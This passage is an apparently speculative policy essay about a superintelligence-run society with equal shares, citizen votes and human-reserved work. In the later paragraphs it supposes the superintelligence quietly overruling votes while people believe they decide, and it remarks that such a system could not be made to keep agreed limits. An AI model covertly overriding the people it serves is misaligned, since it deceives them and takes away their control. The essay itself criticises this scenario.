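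Some of the share scheme's features conflict. Waiting for people to ask avoids implying that they cannot cope, but those who struggle most may be least likely to ask. The system could offer help to everyone at regular intervals, so that an offer would not single anyone out.

Voting could bring back the shame that equal shares remove. A majority might decide that people who do nothing all day deserve less, and the system would then have to find out how everyone spends their time. The country could prevent an ordinary vote from changing equal shares, but then people would control less.

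Reserving work for people can harm those who depend on that work. If voters reserve surgery for humans, Viktor gets his purpose back, but some of his patients die who would have survived if the superintelligence had operated. It would be better to let patients choose. Few would choose Viktor for an operation, but many might want a human nurse to sit with them afterwards, and she would know that they had asked for her.

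The most serious conflict arises if the system would quietly overrule a foolish vote. Voting would then resemble pressing the useless button in Hiroto and Seligman's experiment. Aid recipients also seem to feel less dignity when an agency asks for their views and ignores them than when it never asks. A sham vote might therefore do more harm than the request scheme, in which people are not led to believe they are in charge.

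A real vote, however, means letting people make mistakes that the system could have prevented. The country could set limits in advance, such as letting the system block only decisions that would kill people and requiring it to announce each time it does. Sparrow would point out that nobody could make a superintelligence keep to these limits.

With evidence this weak, it is safer to start by having people run their own schools and roads, because that scheme is easier to leave. They can later vote to hand these services over to the superintelligence. Taking them back could be harder, because people who have never run them may not know how.
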